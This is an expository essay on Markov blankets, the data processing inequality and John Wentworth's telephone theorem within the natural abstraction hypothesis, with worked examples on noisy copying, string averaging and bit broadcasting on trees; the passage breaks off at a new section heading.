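# Markov blankets and information at a distance in the natural abstraction hypothesis

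## Graphical models, Markov blankets and the natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that complicated physical systems have small summaries that are good enough for most predictions, and that many kinds of mind, living or artificial, come to use roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), has developed it in a long series of essays. In one argument for the hypothesis, he models the world as an enormous network of cause and effect and asks what information about one place reaches distant places. His main tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables whose values, once known, make the variables on one side of it independent of those on the other.

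In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) distinguish two claims that discussions of the hypothesis often conflate. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions are, mathematically, functions of information that is redundant (recoverable from many separate places) or conserved. They illustrate universality with a rotating gear. One mind may track its angular velocity and another its temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom inside it.

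Either claim could hold without the other. Minds might converge because they learned from the same teachers or data, and the world might contain a lot of redundant information that some minds have no use for. The argument from Markov blankets bears directly on the redundant information hypothesis and only indirectly on universality.

In the earlier *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth proposed that for most physical systems, the information relevant "far away" fits in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. He also proposed that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought, and that many cognitive architectures converge on them. "Far away" can mean far in space, far in time, or many intermediate steps away. For example, someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles end without knowing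 the route through the Bay Area streets, because the choice of highway and the rough arrival time are enough. In a sealed box of gas, collisions soon scramble the details of the molecules' positions, but the total energy, number of molecules and volume stay constant, and those are the numbers that still help with predictions an hour later. Wentworth thinks something like this must be true fairly often, or science would not work the way it does.

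The intuitive argument for shared concepts is that information that matters to many things in many places will probably matter to whatever a particular agent cares about, as Wentworth argued in the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He accepted that some minds lack concepts that others have (a tribe on an equatorial island may never need one for snow). But he claimed that the available concepts are spaced apart, so two people who both have a concept of snow won't have concepts that differ only slightly. One commenter objected that languages, cultures and academic fields abstract differently even though human brains are nearly identical, and suggested separating the claim that useful summaries exist from the stronger claim that there is a unique set of them.

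Markov blankets are also used in active inference, Karl Friston's theory of how living things persist, perceive and act, where the blanket is a boundary between an organism and its surroundings. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that this use differs so much from the original statistical concept that it needs its own name. We need the original definition to determine whether Wentworth's use and Friston's have more in common than the name.

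### Causal graphs and conditional independence

A causal graph, or Bayesian network, consists of variables joined by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. The variable at the tail of an arrow is a parent and the one at the head is its child. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who coined the term "Bayesian network", uses an example with five variables in *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 2011). The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler influence whether the pavement is wet, which influences whether it is slippery.

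The graph stands for a claim about probabilities, namely that the probability of any complete state of affairs is a product with one factor per variable, each factor depending only on that variable's parents:

P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

The bar means "given". This product is the graph's factorisation. With four seasons and four yes-or-no variables, an unrestricted table of joint probabilities requires 63 independent numbers, while the product requires 17. The product requires fewer only because some arrows are missing. For example, no arrow runs from season to slippery, because in this model the season affects slipperiness only through other variables.

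A missing arrow amounts to a conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if P(x | y, z) = P(x | z) for every combination of y and z that can occur. Pearl's chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* says that Z then "screens off" X from Y, meaning that once Z is known, learning Y adds nothing about X. For example, someone who knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about how slippery it is from the weather report.

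### Measuring information

Information theory puts a number on how much one variable reveals about another. The entropy of X, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x), measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 for a fair coin and about 0.47 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after one learns Y, and the mutual information is the difference:

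I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

I(X;Y) is the average number of bits that learning Y provides about X. It is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero exactly when they are independent.

In a chain of three variables, X → Y → Z, X could be the toss of a fair coin. Y is a written note of the result, which is wrong one time in ten, and Z is a copy of the note, made with the same error rate. The note leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin, so I(X;Y) is about 0.53 bits. The copy disagrees with the coin when exactly one of the two steps introduced an error, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so I(X;Z) is only about 0.32 bits.

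The copyist never saw the coin, so no amount of cleverness on the copyist's part could have pushed the figure above 0.53. This is the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y). The proof is bookkeeping. One can count what Y and Z jointly reveal about X by starting with either of them:

I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

Here I(X;Z|Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows Y. In the chain it is zero, because Y screens off Z from X. That leaves I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z), and the inequality follows because mutual information is never negative. The term I(X;Y|Z) is the information about the coin lost in copying, about 0.21 bits here. It is zero only when the copy keeps everything in the note that bears on the coin, though the copy may drop anything else, such as the handwriting.

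### Pearl's blanket

In the chain, Y is a Markov blanket between X and Z. *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) defines a Markov blanket for a single variable, in a graph of any shape, as a set of other variables that makes it independent of all the rest. The paper shows that the variable's parents, its children, and the children's other parents, which later literature often calls spouses, always form such a set. In the pavement graph, the blanket of rain is the season, the wetness of the pavement and the sprinkler.

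The sprinkler belongs in rain's Markov blanket even though no arrow joins the two. Suppose that, for a fixed season, rain and the sprinkler each have probability 1/2, independently, and that the pavement is wet whenever it has rained or the sprinkler has been on. If the pavement is wet, three equally likely combinations remain, two of them with rain, so the probability of rain is 2/3. Learning that the sprinkler was on lowers that probability to 1/2, while learning that it was off raises it to 1. The sprinkler therefore gives information about rain even when the season and the state of the pavement are known, so the blanket has to include it. This effect is usually called "explaining away". Conditioning on a common cause has the opposite effect. Rain and the sprinkler are correlated over the year as a whole, and knowing the season removes the correlation.

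Under this definition, a blanket need not be small. Adding slipperiness to the blanket of rain produces another blanket. Pearl's 1988 book used the term Markov boundary for a blanket that is no longer a blanket if any member is removed, a distinction that *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) sets out formally. Much current work uses "Markov blanket" for the minimal set, and *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) explicitly adopts that convention. It also states that a variable's parents, children and spouses are the unique minimal set if the distribution is faithful to the graph, meaning that it contains no independences beyond those implied by the arrows.

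Faithfulness can fail simply because the variables were added to the graph in an unhelpful order. For example, suppose we keep only season, rain and sprinkler, and add rain first, then the sprinkler, then the season. Rain and sprinkler are correlated, so an arrow has to join them, and the season is related to both, so it needs an arrow from each. The resulting product gives exactly the right probabilities, but the blanket of rain read off the graph contains both the sprinkler and the season, when the season alone would do. Pearl and colleagues note that, in general, another ordering may display a smaller blanket. We can therefore distinguish a structural blanket, which can be read off the graph as a cut through it, from a statistical blanket, which is any random variable that makes two sides independent, whether or not the arrows show it.

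### The blanket as a cut

Wentworth's argument requires blankets between whole regions, some of them far apart. Generalising Pearl's definition is one way to get them. *Two generalizations of Markov blankets* (2019) defines the blanket of one set of variables within a second set as the smallest part of the second set that screens off the rest of it from the first. In a chain A → B → C → D, the blanket of A within {C, D} is C, so a blanket in this sense need not consist of parents, children and spouses.

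Wentworth handles regions by treating each arrow in the graph as a message that carries the parent's value to the child. If a line divides the graph into two pieces, any influence between them has to travel along an arrow that crosses the line, so the pieces should be independent given the messages on those arrows. For example, if someone shuts a box at noon and opens it at one o'clock, its inside and outside can affect each other only through the walls during that hour, or through the state of the box at the moments of closing and opening.

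Let A and B be the two sides of the line, and let M be the set of all parents whose arrows cross it. The factorisation can be used to prove that the rest of A and the rest of B are independent given M. Each factor in the product involves only one variable and its parents. If the variable is in A, any parent in B belongs to M by definition, and the same holds with the sides exchanged. So once the values in M are fixed, the factors for variables in A depend only on the rest of A, and those for variables in B depend only on the rest of B, which makes the two remainders independent.

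A reader asked Wentworth how this fits with the usual definition, and was bothered that the line had to move when converting one into the other. It does have to move. On the pavement graph:

| Line drawn around | Arrows it crosses | Values one must know | What becomes independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | season → rain; rain → wet | season, rain | nothing is left inside |
| rain and wet | season → rain; sprinkler → wet; wet → slippery | season, sprinkler, wet | rain from slippery |
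| wet and slippery | rain → wet; sprinkler → wet | rain, sprinkler | wet and slippery from season |

A line around rain alone is a valid cut, but it is useless because one of the messages crossing it is rain itself. Wentworth instead draws the line around the variable and its children. When the line encloses rain and wetness, the messages are exactly Pearl's blanket of rain. The sprinkler no longer needs a special clause, because its arrow crosses the line to reach wetness. Conversely, for any line, the variables whose arrows cross it can be removed from both sides, and they form a blanket in Pearl's sense for what is left on each side.

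Wentworth called the two definitions equivalent, which is basically right, but they can give different blankets. Pearl's blanket of wetness includes its child, slipperiness. The blanket given by the line around wetness and slipperiness leaves out slipperiness, because slipperiness has no outgoing arrow to cross the line. The cut isolates the pair, whereas Pearl's blanket isolates wetness alone. The difference hardly matters for an argument about large regions, but anyone converting blankets one variable at a time will encounter it.

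### Whether every line is a blanket

Another reader raised a more serious worry, that calling a line through the graph a Markov blanket sounds trivial. The proof works for any line, so every line is a blanket. And if the arrows mean "has any effect on", calling a line a blanket only means that the two sides are independent except in the ways they are dependent.

Wentworth largely conceded the point. He replied that it is substantive to claim that a particular set of variables is a blanket between two particular things, because this means that there are no other channels between them. The reader then suggested two ways of understanding this. The relation among several cuts might be what matters, since if three lines are drawn at random, usually none of them separates the other two. Or it might matter that nobody starts with the full graph, so a list of the arrows crossing a cut is a real conjecture.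 Wentworth accepted both, saying that the first matters for most applications and the second mainly for science, where working out the causal structure is part of the job.

This reply seems correct, and it shows that the empirical content is in the graph's missing arrows. Given a graph, it is a theorem that a line is a blanket, so this tells us nothing about the world. If every pair of variables had an arrow between them, any line would still count as a blanket, but the list of parents would include every variable on at least one side, leaving nothing on that side to be independent. A short list is possible only where most arrows are absent, and their absence is a factual claim that can be wrong. For example, anyone who draws a line separating season, rain and sprinkler from wetness and slipperiness claims that the season affects the pavement only through rain and the sprinkler. Fallen leaves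 would refute that claim, because autumn days would be more slippery than other days with the same rain and sprinkler setting. Constraint-based methods of causal discovery, which infer a graph from data, depend on tests of this kind, and *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) surveys them.

In Wentworth's argument, arrows are missing from the graph because physical influence spreads only from neighbour to neighbour. A shell of matter around an object, followed through time, therefore carries all influence between the object and everything outside the shell. The same is true of a wider shell around the first. His telephone theorem describes what information gets through a long succession of such shells.

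## Nested Markov blankets and the telephone theorem

In the game of telephone, players stand in a line and whisper a message from one to the next, and the last player says what they heard. Wentworth's telephone theorem treats physical influence as a long game of telephone. The players are shells of matter around an object, and the message is the state of each shell over time. The theorem is about what information about the object remains in a distant shell after passing through many others.

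### Layers in space and time

Wentworth's main example is measuring a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away. Information about the temperature passes through the layers of air in between. Some of the heat travels as infrared light or through the worktop, but a closed shell around the toaster crosses those routes too.

Air farther from the toaster is cooler, but cooling alone destroys no information. Suppose each layer were exactly 10 percent closer to room temperature than the layer inside it. Ten layers out, the air's excess over room temperature would be about 35 percent of the toaster's, so anyone who knew the rule could divide that excess by 0.35 and recover the toaster's temperature. Stray air currents do destroy information, because they shift the temperature by unpredictable amounts that nobody farther out can correct for.

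One reader pointed out that information sometimes seems to travel a great distance in a single hop, as when someone sees a star. Wentworth replied that starlight still passes through many layers, because it crosses light years of mostly empty space and could fade or hit something anywhere on the way. It seems like one hop because almost nothing happens to the light at each step, so distance alone doesn't degrade a message.

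Blankets have to nest in time as well as in space. Suppose a box that is shut from noon to 1:00 stands in a crate that is shut from 11:50 to 1:10. Anything that passes between the inside of the box during that hour and the world outside the crate has to cross both blankets. If the crate stayed open until 12:30, the contents of the box could affect the rest of the room before then without crossing the crate's blanket, so the two blankets would not nest.

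Layers can also follow one another purely in time. For the sealed box of gas, Wentworth takes the message M_n to be the complete microscopic state of the gas at the nth moment. Collisions amplify tiny quantum uncertainties until only the conserved quantities help predict the gas's later state. Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, gives a similar example in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023), in which someone numbers the molecules and wants to predict the velocity of number 57 after a long time. They could do so with precise enough knowledge of the starting state and enough computing power. Everyone with substantially less than that, including a superintelligence, would make the same forecast, the standard statistical distribution of molecular velocities for a gas with that average energy.

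If the gas in the example follows exact classical laws, each complete snapshot determines both the next snapshot and the previous one, so no information is strictly lost, though it becomes impossible to use in practice. In Wentworth's version, information is lost because quantum noise enters between snapshots. Rounding the snapshots to what an instrument can measure would also lose information, but rounded snapshots generally don't form blankets, because earlier readings help determine the digits that the latest reading left out.

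### From nested blankets to a Markov chain

Let A_0, A_1, A_2 and so on be regions of the causal graph, each containing the one before it. Let M_n be the set of variables at the tails of the arrows that cross the boundary of A_n in either direction. The factorisation argument for a single cut shows that, given M_n, the remaining variables inside A_n are independent of the remaining variables outside it.

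All the earlier messages lie inside A_n or belong to M_n. An arrow that crosses an inner boundary either stays within A_n, in which case its parent is inside, or goes on to cross the boundary of A_n, in which case its parent belongs to M_n by definition. By the same reasoning, all the later messages lie outside A_n or belong to M_n. It follows that

P(M_{n+1} | M_n, M_{n−1}, …, M_0) = P(M_{n+1} | M_n)

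A sequence with this property is a Markov chain, written M_0 → M_1 → M_2 → …. The arrows mean only that each message screens off the earlier ones from the later ones. Causes can run inwards as well as outwards. Heat from the toaster passes outwards through a shell around it, cold air from an open window passes inwards, and the message includes both.

### How Wentworth arrived at the theorem

In 2021 Wentworth set aside six months to find ways to compute which information about a simulated system is relevant far away. He could already do this for linear systems, and he hoped to handle chaotic ones by approximating them as linear within small regions. The plan failed because chaos isn't a local property. A chaotic system eventually returns close to where it started, after passing through states far outside any small region, so studying the region alone doesn't show which information the chaos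 will wipe out.

He then tried to generalise the fact that, in deterministic chaos, everything except the conserved quantities behaves as if at random in the long run. With a little mathematics, he found that one variable can pass on all its information about another only through a quantity that is exactly equal on both sides. He wanted results about probabilistic systems and thought this one was useless for them, so he dropped it.

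Two and a half months later, he was looking again at a diagram of nested Markov blankets. He had already spent many hours on it, sure that there was something nontrivial to say about them. This time he realized that mutual information can't increase from one blanket to the next, so it must approach a limit, and that near the limit it hardly changes, which was the condition he had abandoned.

### Equal information means a deterministic constraint

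The data processing inequality gives I(M_0;M_{n+1}) ≤ I(M_0;M_n). Mutual information can't fall below zero, so if it starts out finite, I(M_0;M_n) converges as n grows and the total loss over all steps is finite. If the first layer holds 100 bits about the object, then at most 1,000 of the later steps can lose a tenth of a bit or more, however long the chain is.

What remains is to describe the steps at which nothing is lost. Leon Lang did this for variables with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. He proved that I(M_0;M_n) = I(M_0;M_{n+1}) holds if and only if there are functions f_n and f_{n+1} with two properties:

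1. f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) with probability one.
2. P(M_0 | M_n = m) = P(M_0 | f_n(M_n) = f_n(m)) for every possible value m, and the same holds for n+1.

Property 1 is the deterministic constraint. Property 2 ensures that the constraint carries all the information the layers contain about M_0. Without Property 2, the theorem would be trivial, since two functions that always return zero satisfy Property 1.

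In the game of telephone, the number of syllables might be the only thing that players pass on reliably. If every player keeps it exactly, f_n can be the syllable count. The functions may also differ from layer to layer. For example, if every player turns "yes" into "no" and "no" into "yes", no information is lost, because f_n can return the message unchanged at even positions and swapped at odd ones.

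For the proof, suppose first that the two layers hold equal information about M_0. Because M_n screens off M_{n+1} from M_0, the bookkeeping identity behind the data processing inequality reduces to

I(M_0;M_n) = I(M_0;M_{n+1}) + I(M_0;M_n | M_{n+1})

Equality makes the last term zero, so M_{n+1} also screens off M_n from M_0. Each layer now makes the other superfluous. For any pair of values m and m′ that M_n and M_{n+1} can take together,

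P(M_0 | M_n = m) = P(M_0 | M_n = m, M_{n+1} = m′) = P(M_0 | M_{n+1} = m′)

Let f_n(m) be the posterior distribution P(M_0 | M_n = m), and define f_{n+1} in the same way. The equation above is then property 1. Property 2 holds because f_n groups together the values of M_n that lead to the same posterior p, and averaging the posteriors over those values gives p.

Conversely, suppose that functions with both properties exist. Let m and m′ be values of M_n and M_{n+1} that can occur together, and let c be the common value of f_n(m) and f_{n+1}(m′). The events f_n(M_n) = c and f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}) = c coincide except with probability zero, so conditioning on either gives the same posterior for M_0. By property 2, this posterior equals both the posterior given m and the posterior given m′. M_n therefore adds no information about M_0 once M_{n+1} is known, so the last term in the identity is zero and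 the two layers hold equal information about M_0.

The function can be the posterior or any relabelling that gives different posteriors different labels, which is why a syllable count can stand in for a distribution over all possible original messages.

### Convergence

Real chains may keep losing a little information at every step without ever reaching exact equality, so Lang's equivalence doesn't apply to them directly. In 2023, Jenner and colleagues gave a general statement for chains of variables that are either discrete or have probability densities. There are functions f_n such that f_n(M_n) preserves everything M_n reveals about M_0 and converges in probability to some random variable. This means that, for any tolerance, the chance that f_n(M_n) differs from its limit by more than that tolerance shrinks to zero as n grows. The functions can again be the posteriors.

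Their proof, which Chan worked out in full, adapts the argument from equal information to the case where the information is only nearly equal. Far along the chain, M_n adds very little information about M_0 to what a later layer already provides. M_n and M_0 are therefore almost independent given the later layer, so the two posteriors are close with high probability.

Convergence also follows in a few lines from Lévy's downward theorem, a standard result in probability theory about predictions made from less and less information. *Lecture 11* of Sebastien Roch's course notes on probability states the theorem in terms of sigma-fields. A sigma-field is, roughly, the collection of yes-or-no questions that a given body of information settles. Let Z be a random quantity whose absolute value has a finite mean, and let G_1, G_2, … be sigma-fields, each contained in the one before. Then the conditional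 expectations E[Z | G_n] converge with probability one to the conditional expectation of Z given the sigma-field of questions common to all the G_n. *Martingale Convergence Theorems*, the documentation for a set of proofs in the proof checker Lean, also includes the theorem.

To apply it, let G_n be the sigma-field of all the messages from the nth onwards. It shrinks as n grows, because each step drops one message. Later messages add nothing about M_0 for someone who knows M_n, so

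P(M_0 = x | M_n) = P(M_0 = x | M_n, M_{n+1}, M_{n+2}, …)

Now let Z be 1 when M_0 = x and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is then E[Z | G_n], and Lévy's theorem gives

P(M_0 = x | M_n) → P(M_0 = x | T) with probability one

Here T is the tail sigma-field, the collection of events that are jointly determined by the messages from the nth onwards, for every n. Since the posteriors all approach the same limit, the difference between successive posteriors goes to zero, which is the limiting form of the deterministic constraint. The derivation also gives slightly more than convergence in probability and identifies the limit as what the tail reveals about M_0.

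If M_0 has finitely many values, the posterior's average uncertainty also converges, so I(M_0;M_n) tends to the information that the tail holds about M_0. *Convergence of Markov chains in information divergence* proves more generally that information divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, is continuous along a shrinking sequence of sigma-fields. Mutual information is a special case of information divergence. The statistician Andrew Barron had already used the chain rule of information to prove limits of this kind in *Limits of information, Markov chains, and projection* (2000). The convergence half of the telephone theorem was therefore available to probabilists well before 2021. Wentworth's contribution was to apply it to nested blankets and to read the limit as a constraint between layers.

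### Two bits, one of them noisy

Suppose each layer consists of two bits, which start out as independent tosses of a fair coin. At every step the steady bit is an exact copy of its predecessor, while the noisy bit flips with probability 0.1. After n steps the noisy bit disagrees with its original if it has flipped an odd number of times, which has probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2. This gives the following amounts of information about the original layer:

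| Steps | Chance that the noisy bit is now wrong | Bits it reveals about its original | Bits the whole layer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.531 | 1.531 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 0.320 | 1.320 |
| 5 | 0.336 | 0.079 | 1.079 |
| 10 | 0.446 | 0.008 | 1.008 |
| 20 | 0.494 | 0.0001 | 1.0001 |

The total falls towards one bit, which in the limit comes entirely from the steady copy. Wentworth summarizes the theorem as the claim that, in the long run, information either survives perfectly or disappears completely. Here, the steadily copied bit survives and the other disappears.

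The posteriors show this in more detail. If the noisy bit is 1 in a layer one step out, the original noisy bit was 1 with probability 0.9. That probability falls to 0.664 at five steps, 0.554 at ten, and 0.506 at twenty. The original steady bit is known with certainty at every distance. As the distance grows, the posterior for the original pair therefore approaches one that depends only on the steady bit, and the only constraint that survives is that the steady bits of successive layers are equal.

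The full posteriors of neighbouring layers are not exactly equal at any finite step. From the first layer to the second, the probability that the original noisy bit was 1 moves from 0.9 to either 0.82 or 0.18, depending on whether the bit has flipped. From the twentieth to the twenty-first, it moves from 0.506 to about 0.505 or 0.495. The posteriors become equal only in the limit, which is all the general theorem guarantees.

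The all-or-nothing summary can mislead. If the steady bit in the example has a one-in-ten chance of being miscopied at the first step, and every later copy is exact, then every layer from the first onwards carries 0.531 bits of information about the original. Wentworth notes that partial uncertainty can enter early in the chain like this. Only the transmission between late layers has to be nearly perfect, so a late layer may perfectly transmit a poor record of the object at the centre.

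### The proof needs no causes

One reader asked Wentworth whether his proof depends on the graph being causal, since it seemed to use only the way the probabilities factorise. It doesn't, because every step in the proofs above relies only on conditional independence, which has no direction. For example, the chain M_0 → M_1 → M_2 implies the same independences as M_2 → M_1 → M_0.

The theorem therefore also applies to chains that run from effect to cause. Let M_0 be the current state of the atmosphere and M_n its complete state n hours ago, and treat the atmosphere as a closed system. Earlier states provide less information about today's weather, and whatever information remains in the limit is what a forecaster could have known arbitrarily long ago. Causation matters earlier in Wentworth's argument, where he expects the world's graph to have thin, nested blankets because causal influence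 is local.

### Lang's objection that the theorem is close to a tautology

In what he called an uncharitable summary, Lang wrote that the mathematics seemed to him "pretty tautological", though he also found it interesting and the proof nontrivial. On his reading, the theorem has two parts. The first is that the posterior P(M_0 | M_n) is enough to predict M_0 from M_n as well as possible, which is true by definition. The second is that these posteriors eventually converge, because a finite amount of information can't keep being lost forever.

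The short derivation from Lévy's theorem supports him. It assumes nothing about physics, and nothing about the layers except the Markov property, so it holds whether or not the world has convenient summaries. Jenner and colleagues make a related complaint in the appendix to their review, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*. The core of the theorem is only that P(M_0 | M_n) and P(M_0 | M_{n+1}) agree in the limit, but writing it with unspecified functions f_n makes it easy to imagine that they stand for interpretable concepts, or for small ones.

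Lang suspected that Wentworth wanted a stronger result, with familiar quantities such as the pressure of a gas or the length of a message replacing the posteriors. Lang had no idea how to find such quantities in a general system. The theorem guarantees that some function carries the surviving information, but the only function it supplies is a probability distribution over every possible state of the object.

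He also noticed that the theorem seems to go in the wrong direction. An abstraction of a toaster should be a summary of the toaster that helps to predict distant things, whereas f_n is a summary of a distant layer that helps to predict the toaster. This problem is easier to fix. The distribution P(M_n | M_0) captures the part of M_0 that matters for predicting layer n. Layer n+1 depends on M_0 only through layer n, so P(M_n | M_0) determines P(M_{n+1} | M_0). The summary needed for a more distant layer is therefore a function of the summary needed for a nearer one. In the two-bit example, someone predicting the twentieth layer loses almost nothing by keeping only the original steady bit.

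### What the theorem was meant to buy

Wentworth wanted the theorem mainly as a computational tool. He hoped to run experiments to find the abstractions in a simulated environment and compare them with the ones that people or neural networks use. The obvious method is to calculate the distribution of one part of the system given a distant part, which means averaging over everything in between. This problem is #P-complete in general, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The answer can also be too large to write down. If a piece of a chair consists of 50 small patches of wood, each with ten possible states, a full table of their joint probabilities has 10⁵⁰ entries.

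To find constraints, one searches for functions f and g such that f(M_n) = g(M_{n+1}), by solving equations or optimising. The search involves only neighbouring layers. To show that a gas still has the energy it started with an hour ago, a physicist checks that a single collision leaves the total unchanged and that no energy escapes through the walls. This does not require computing the joint distribution of all the molecules at both times. The functions f and g also store the result compactly. Wentworth was encouraged by statistical mechanics, where physicists have long described a gas in equilibrium by its conserved quantities. This method covers information that lasts through time, and he thought the theorem extended it to information that travels in any direction.

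Jenner and colleagues doubted that the theorem delivers this much, and their doubt seems justified. Defining f_n as the posterior doesn't help someone doing the search, because calculating that posterior is the problem they wanted to avoid. However, a constraint found in some other way is easy to use. If f_0(M_0) = f_1(M_1) = … = f_n(M_n) with probability one, then layer n determines f_0(M_0), so I(M_0;M_n) is at least the entropy of f_0(M_0). In the two-bit example, knowing that the steady bit never changes is enough to prove that at least one bit of information survives at any distance, without any calculation about the noisy bit.

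Failing to find further constraints doesn't show that the rest of the information is gone. The search may have missed one, and some constraints hold only in the limit, so no pair of neighbouring layers satisfies them exactly.

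## Noisy copies, error correction and finite distances

Wentworth's essay *The Telephone Theorem* has the heading "Information Not Perfectly Conserved Is Completely Lost". But it also includes an example, which he calls "the big loophole", where every copy is inaccurate and information about the original still travels infinitely far.

### Strings copied twice

Someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. The length of each new piece has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The person then copies each new piece twice in the same way, and so on. Layer n has 2ⁿ strings. Layer n is a Markov blanket because earlier strings affect later ones only through it.

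Any single string in layer n has accumulated n errors, so its error variance is nσ², which grows without limit. The layer's average does much better. Let A_n be the average length in layer n and A_0 the original length. Every string has exactly two copies, so A_n equals A_{n−1} plus the average of 2ⁿ fresh errors, which has variance σ²/2ⁿ. Adding these up gives

variance of (A_n − A_0) = σ²(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ) = σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

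The average of a layer at any depth measures the original, A_0, at least as well as one direct copy would. The average also contains all the information in the layer about A_0, because all the strings are related to A_0 in the same way and the best estimate weights them equally.

Suppose the original lengths are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10σ. The last column shows what happens if the person makes only one copy at each step.

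| Layer | Strings | Typical change in the average since the previous layer | Bits about the original | Bits with one copy per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.71σ | 3.83 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50σ | 3.53 | 2.84 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.18σ | 3.35 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.03σ | 3.33 | 1.73 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.001σ | 3.33 | 1.29 |

The information goes to zero with one copy per step, but levels off at about 3.33 bits with two. The constraint that successive averages are nearly equal carries the remaining information.

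That constraint has zero probability of holding exactly, because the difference between A_n and A_{n+1} is a continuous random quantity. Replacing the average with another function doesn't help. Any set of lengths in one layer could follow any set in the layer before, so only constant functions agree exactly between the two.

Jenner and colleagues warn that this makes it easy to misread the theorem. The chance that the two averages lie within any given tolerance of each other rises towards one, but the chance that they are exactly equal, f_n(M_n) = f_{n+1}(M_{n+1}), is zero at every layer. The phrase "with probability 1 in the limit" wrongly suggests that the chance of exact equality rises towards one. They acknowledge that Wentworth knew this. However, his later summary omitted the loophole and described the quantities as exactly equal, so someone who read only the summary would probably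 conclude that inexact constraints carry no information over long distances.

### Broadcasting a bit on a tree

Probability theorists have studied the same situation for a single bit. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, start with a fair random bit at the root of a tree. Every node passes its bit to its children, and each child independently receives the wrong value with probability e. The problem is to guess the root's bit from the bits in layer n when n is very large.

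Intuition is unreliable here. In 1975 the mathematician Frank Spitzer claimed a result implying that the distant layers of a regular tree always end up independent of the root. Teturo Kamae published a counterexample in 1977, but the exact threshold was not found until 1995.

A rough calculation gives the right threshold. Write the bits as +1 and −1, and let θ = 1 − 2e. If the root is +1, a bit n steps below it has an average value of θⁿ, so on a binary tree the bits in layer n add up to (2θ)ⁿ on average. If those bits were independent, their sum would have a variance of about 2ⁿ. The square of the signal divided by the variance is then (2θ²)ⁿ, which grows if 2θ² > 1 and shrinks if 2θ² < 1. In reality the bits are correlated, because cousins inherit the same early errors. This keeps the guess from ever becoming certain, but it doesn't move the threshold. The root's bit remains partly recoverable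 at infinite depth exactly when

2(1 − 2e)² > 1, that is, when e is below about 0.146

A flip rate of 0.1 is below this threshold. In a chain, the copy after 20 steps matches the original only 50.6 percent of the time. Any single bit in layer 20 of the binary tree is just as unreliable, but the million or so bits together allow a much better guess about the root. A lower bound from Evans and colleagues implies that the best guess is correct at least 72 percent of the time at every depth. It can't be correct more than 90 percent of the time, because that is the limit even with a perfect reading of the first layer. At a flip rate of 0.2, however, their upper bound on the information in layer n is 0.72ⁿ bits, so the million or so bits in layer 20 together hold at most 0.0014 bits of information about the root.

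With more copies, information can survive more noise. Gu, Roozbehani and Polyanskiy (2020) explain in *Broadcasting on trees near criticality* that if every node has d children, the threshold is a flip rate of ½(1 − 1/√d). With ten children, information survives flip rates up to 0.34. They also show that the surviving amount is zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to how far the flip rate is below it. On a binary tree with a flip rate of 0.136, about 0.01 below the threshold, their bounds put it at roughly 0.08 to 0.14 bits. Depending on the flip rate, any fraction of the information can therefore survive.

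Kamae's counterexample provides a constraint for this system. Above the threshold value of θ, the sum of the bits divided by (2θ)ⁿ converges to a random quantity that depends on the root, so its value is nearly the same in successive layers. Some constraints that hold only in the limit seem not to depend on averaging independent errors in this way, although Wentworth suspected that they all do. For example, a single bit whose flip rate is 1/10 at the first step, 1/100 at the second, 1/1,000 at the third and so on matches its original value about 89 percent of the time in the limit, without any averaging.

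Trees on which each node holds one of many symbols are a less contrived exception. Information about the root can then survive at noise levels where the analogue of the inequality above fails, according to *The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels*. At those levels, the number of nodes with each symbol carries no information about the root in the limit, so the information must be in how the symbols are arranged. *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026) studies the harder problem in which an observer sees only a noisy version of the last layer. Gu and colleagues note that this problem has the same threshold as simply counting symbols. Above that noise level, a sufficiently blurred view of the last layer carries no information about the root.

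It is unclear how often physical systems branch fast enough to preserve a bit without error correction. The number of nodes in a binary tree doubles with each layer, while the area of a shell in ordinary space grows only with the square of its radius. For a tree with n² nodes in layer n, the upper bound from Evans and colleagues becomes n²θ²ⁿ bits, which goes to zero for any fixed flip rate above zero. At a flip rate of 0.1, layer 50 would hold less than a millionth of a bit. With branching this slow, the copies have to be compared and corrected along the way for the bit to survive.

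### Asking again and correcting errors

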